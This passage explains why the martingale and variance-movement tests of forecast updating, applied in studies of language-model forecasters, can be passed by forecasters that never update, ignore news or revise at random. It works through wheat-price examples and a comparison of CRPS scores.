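None of these studies tested a variance that a model stated. The study by He and colleagues used the probability of "yes", and Kim's and Akke's groups used the probabilities of separate options. For a single probability, the variance follows from the mean, and the movement test reduces to a check for drift towards 50%. It can't detect any error in an update that starts at 50%. A forecaster who went from 50% to 75% on every question would pass, although the direction of every revision was predictable. A tester would have to ask a model for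 distributions of a quantity before and after real news to find out whether its stated variance falls by the right amount.

### Passing without learning

A model that never changes its mean forecast passes the martingale test, because all its revisions are zero. It also passes the movement test if its stated variance stays the same. The movement test does catch a model that becomes more confident without responding to new information. For example, if the model keeps its mean at 100 while cutting its variance from 100 to 64 as the harvest approaches, its squared revisions should average 36, but they average zero.

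Ignoring some of the news is equally hard to detect. Augenblick and Rabin note that a person who misses a signal still satisfies the equality, as does one who updates correctly on the wrong theory of where the signals come from. *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models* (2026) notes that some news should change only the spread. For example, a report on trade talks might leave the mean wheat price at 100 euros but change the variance from 100 to either 50 or 150, with equal probability. A model that responded correctly would show no movement in the mean and no average fall in variance, and so would a model that ignored the report.

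Random revisions can also pass these tests. Clements and colleagues quote the economist William Nordhaus's 1987 remark that a baboon with a random-number generator could produce forecasts that pass a test of this kind. Suppose a forecaster starts with a correct mean and a correct variance of 100, adds a random step with a variance of 36 to the mean, and then states a variance of 64. The forecaster passes both tests, but comparing the revised forecasts with actual harvests would reveal the problem, because the errors now have a variance of 136.

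We can detect the model that never updates by comparing it with a better-informed forecaster. If prices are normally distributed, a forecaster who uses the crop report correctly and states a variance of 64 will have an average CRPS of 4.5 euros, against 5.6 for the model that ignored the report. Comparing the model's forecasts with outcomes alone doesn't reveal the problem, because its errors have the variance of 100 that it states.
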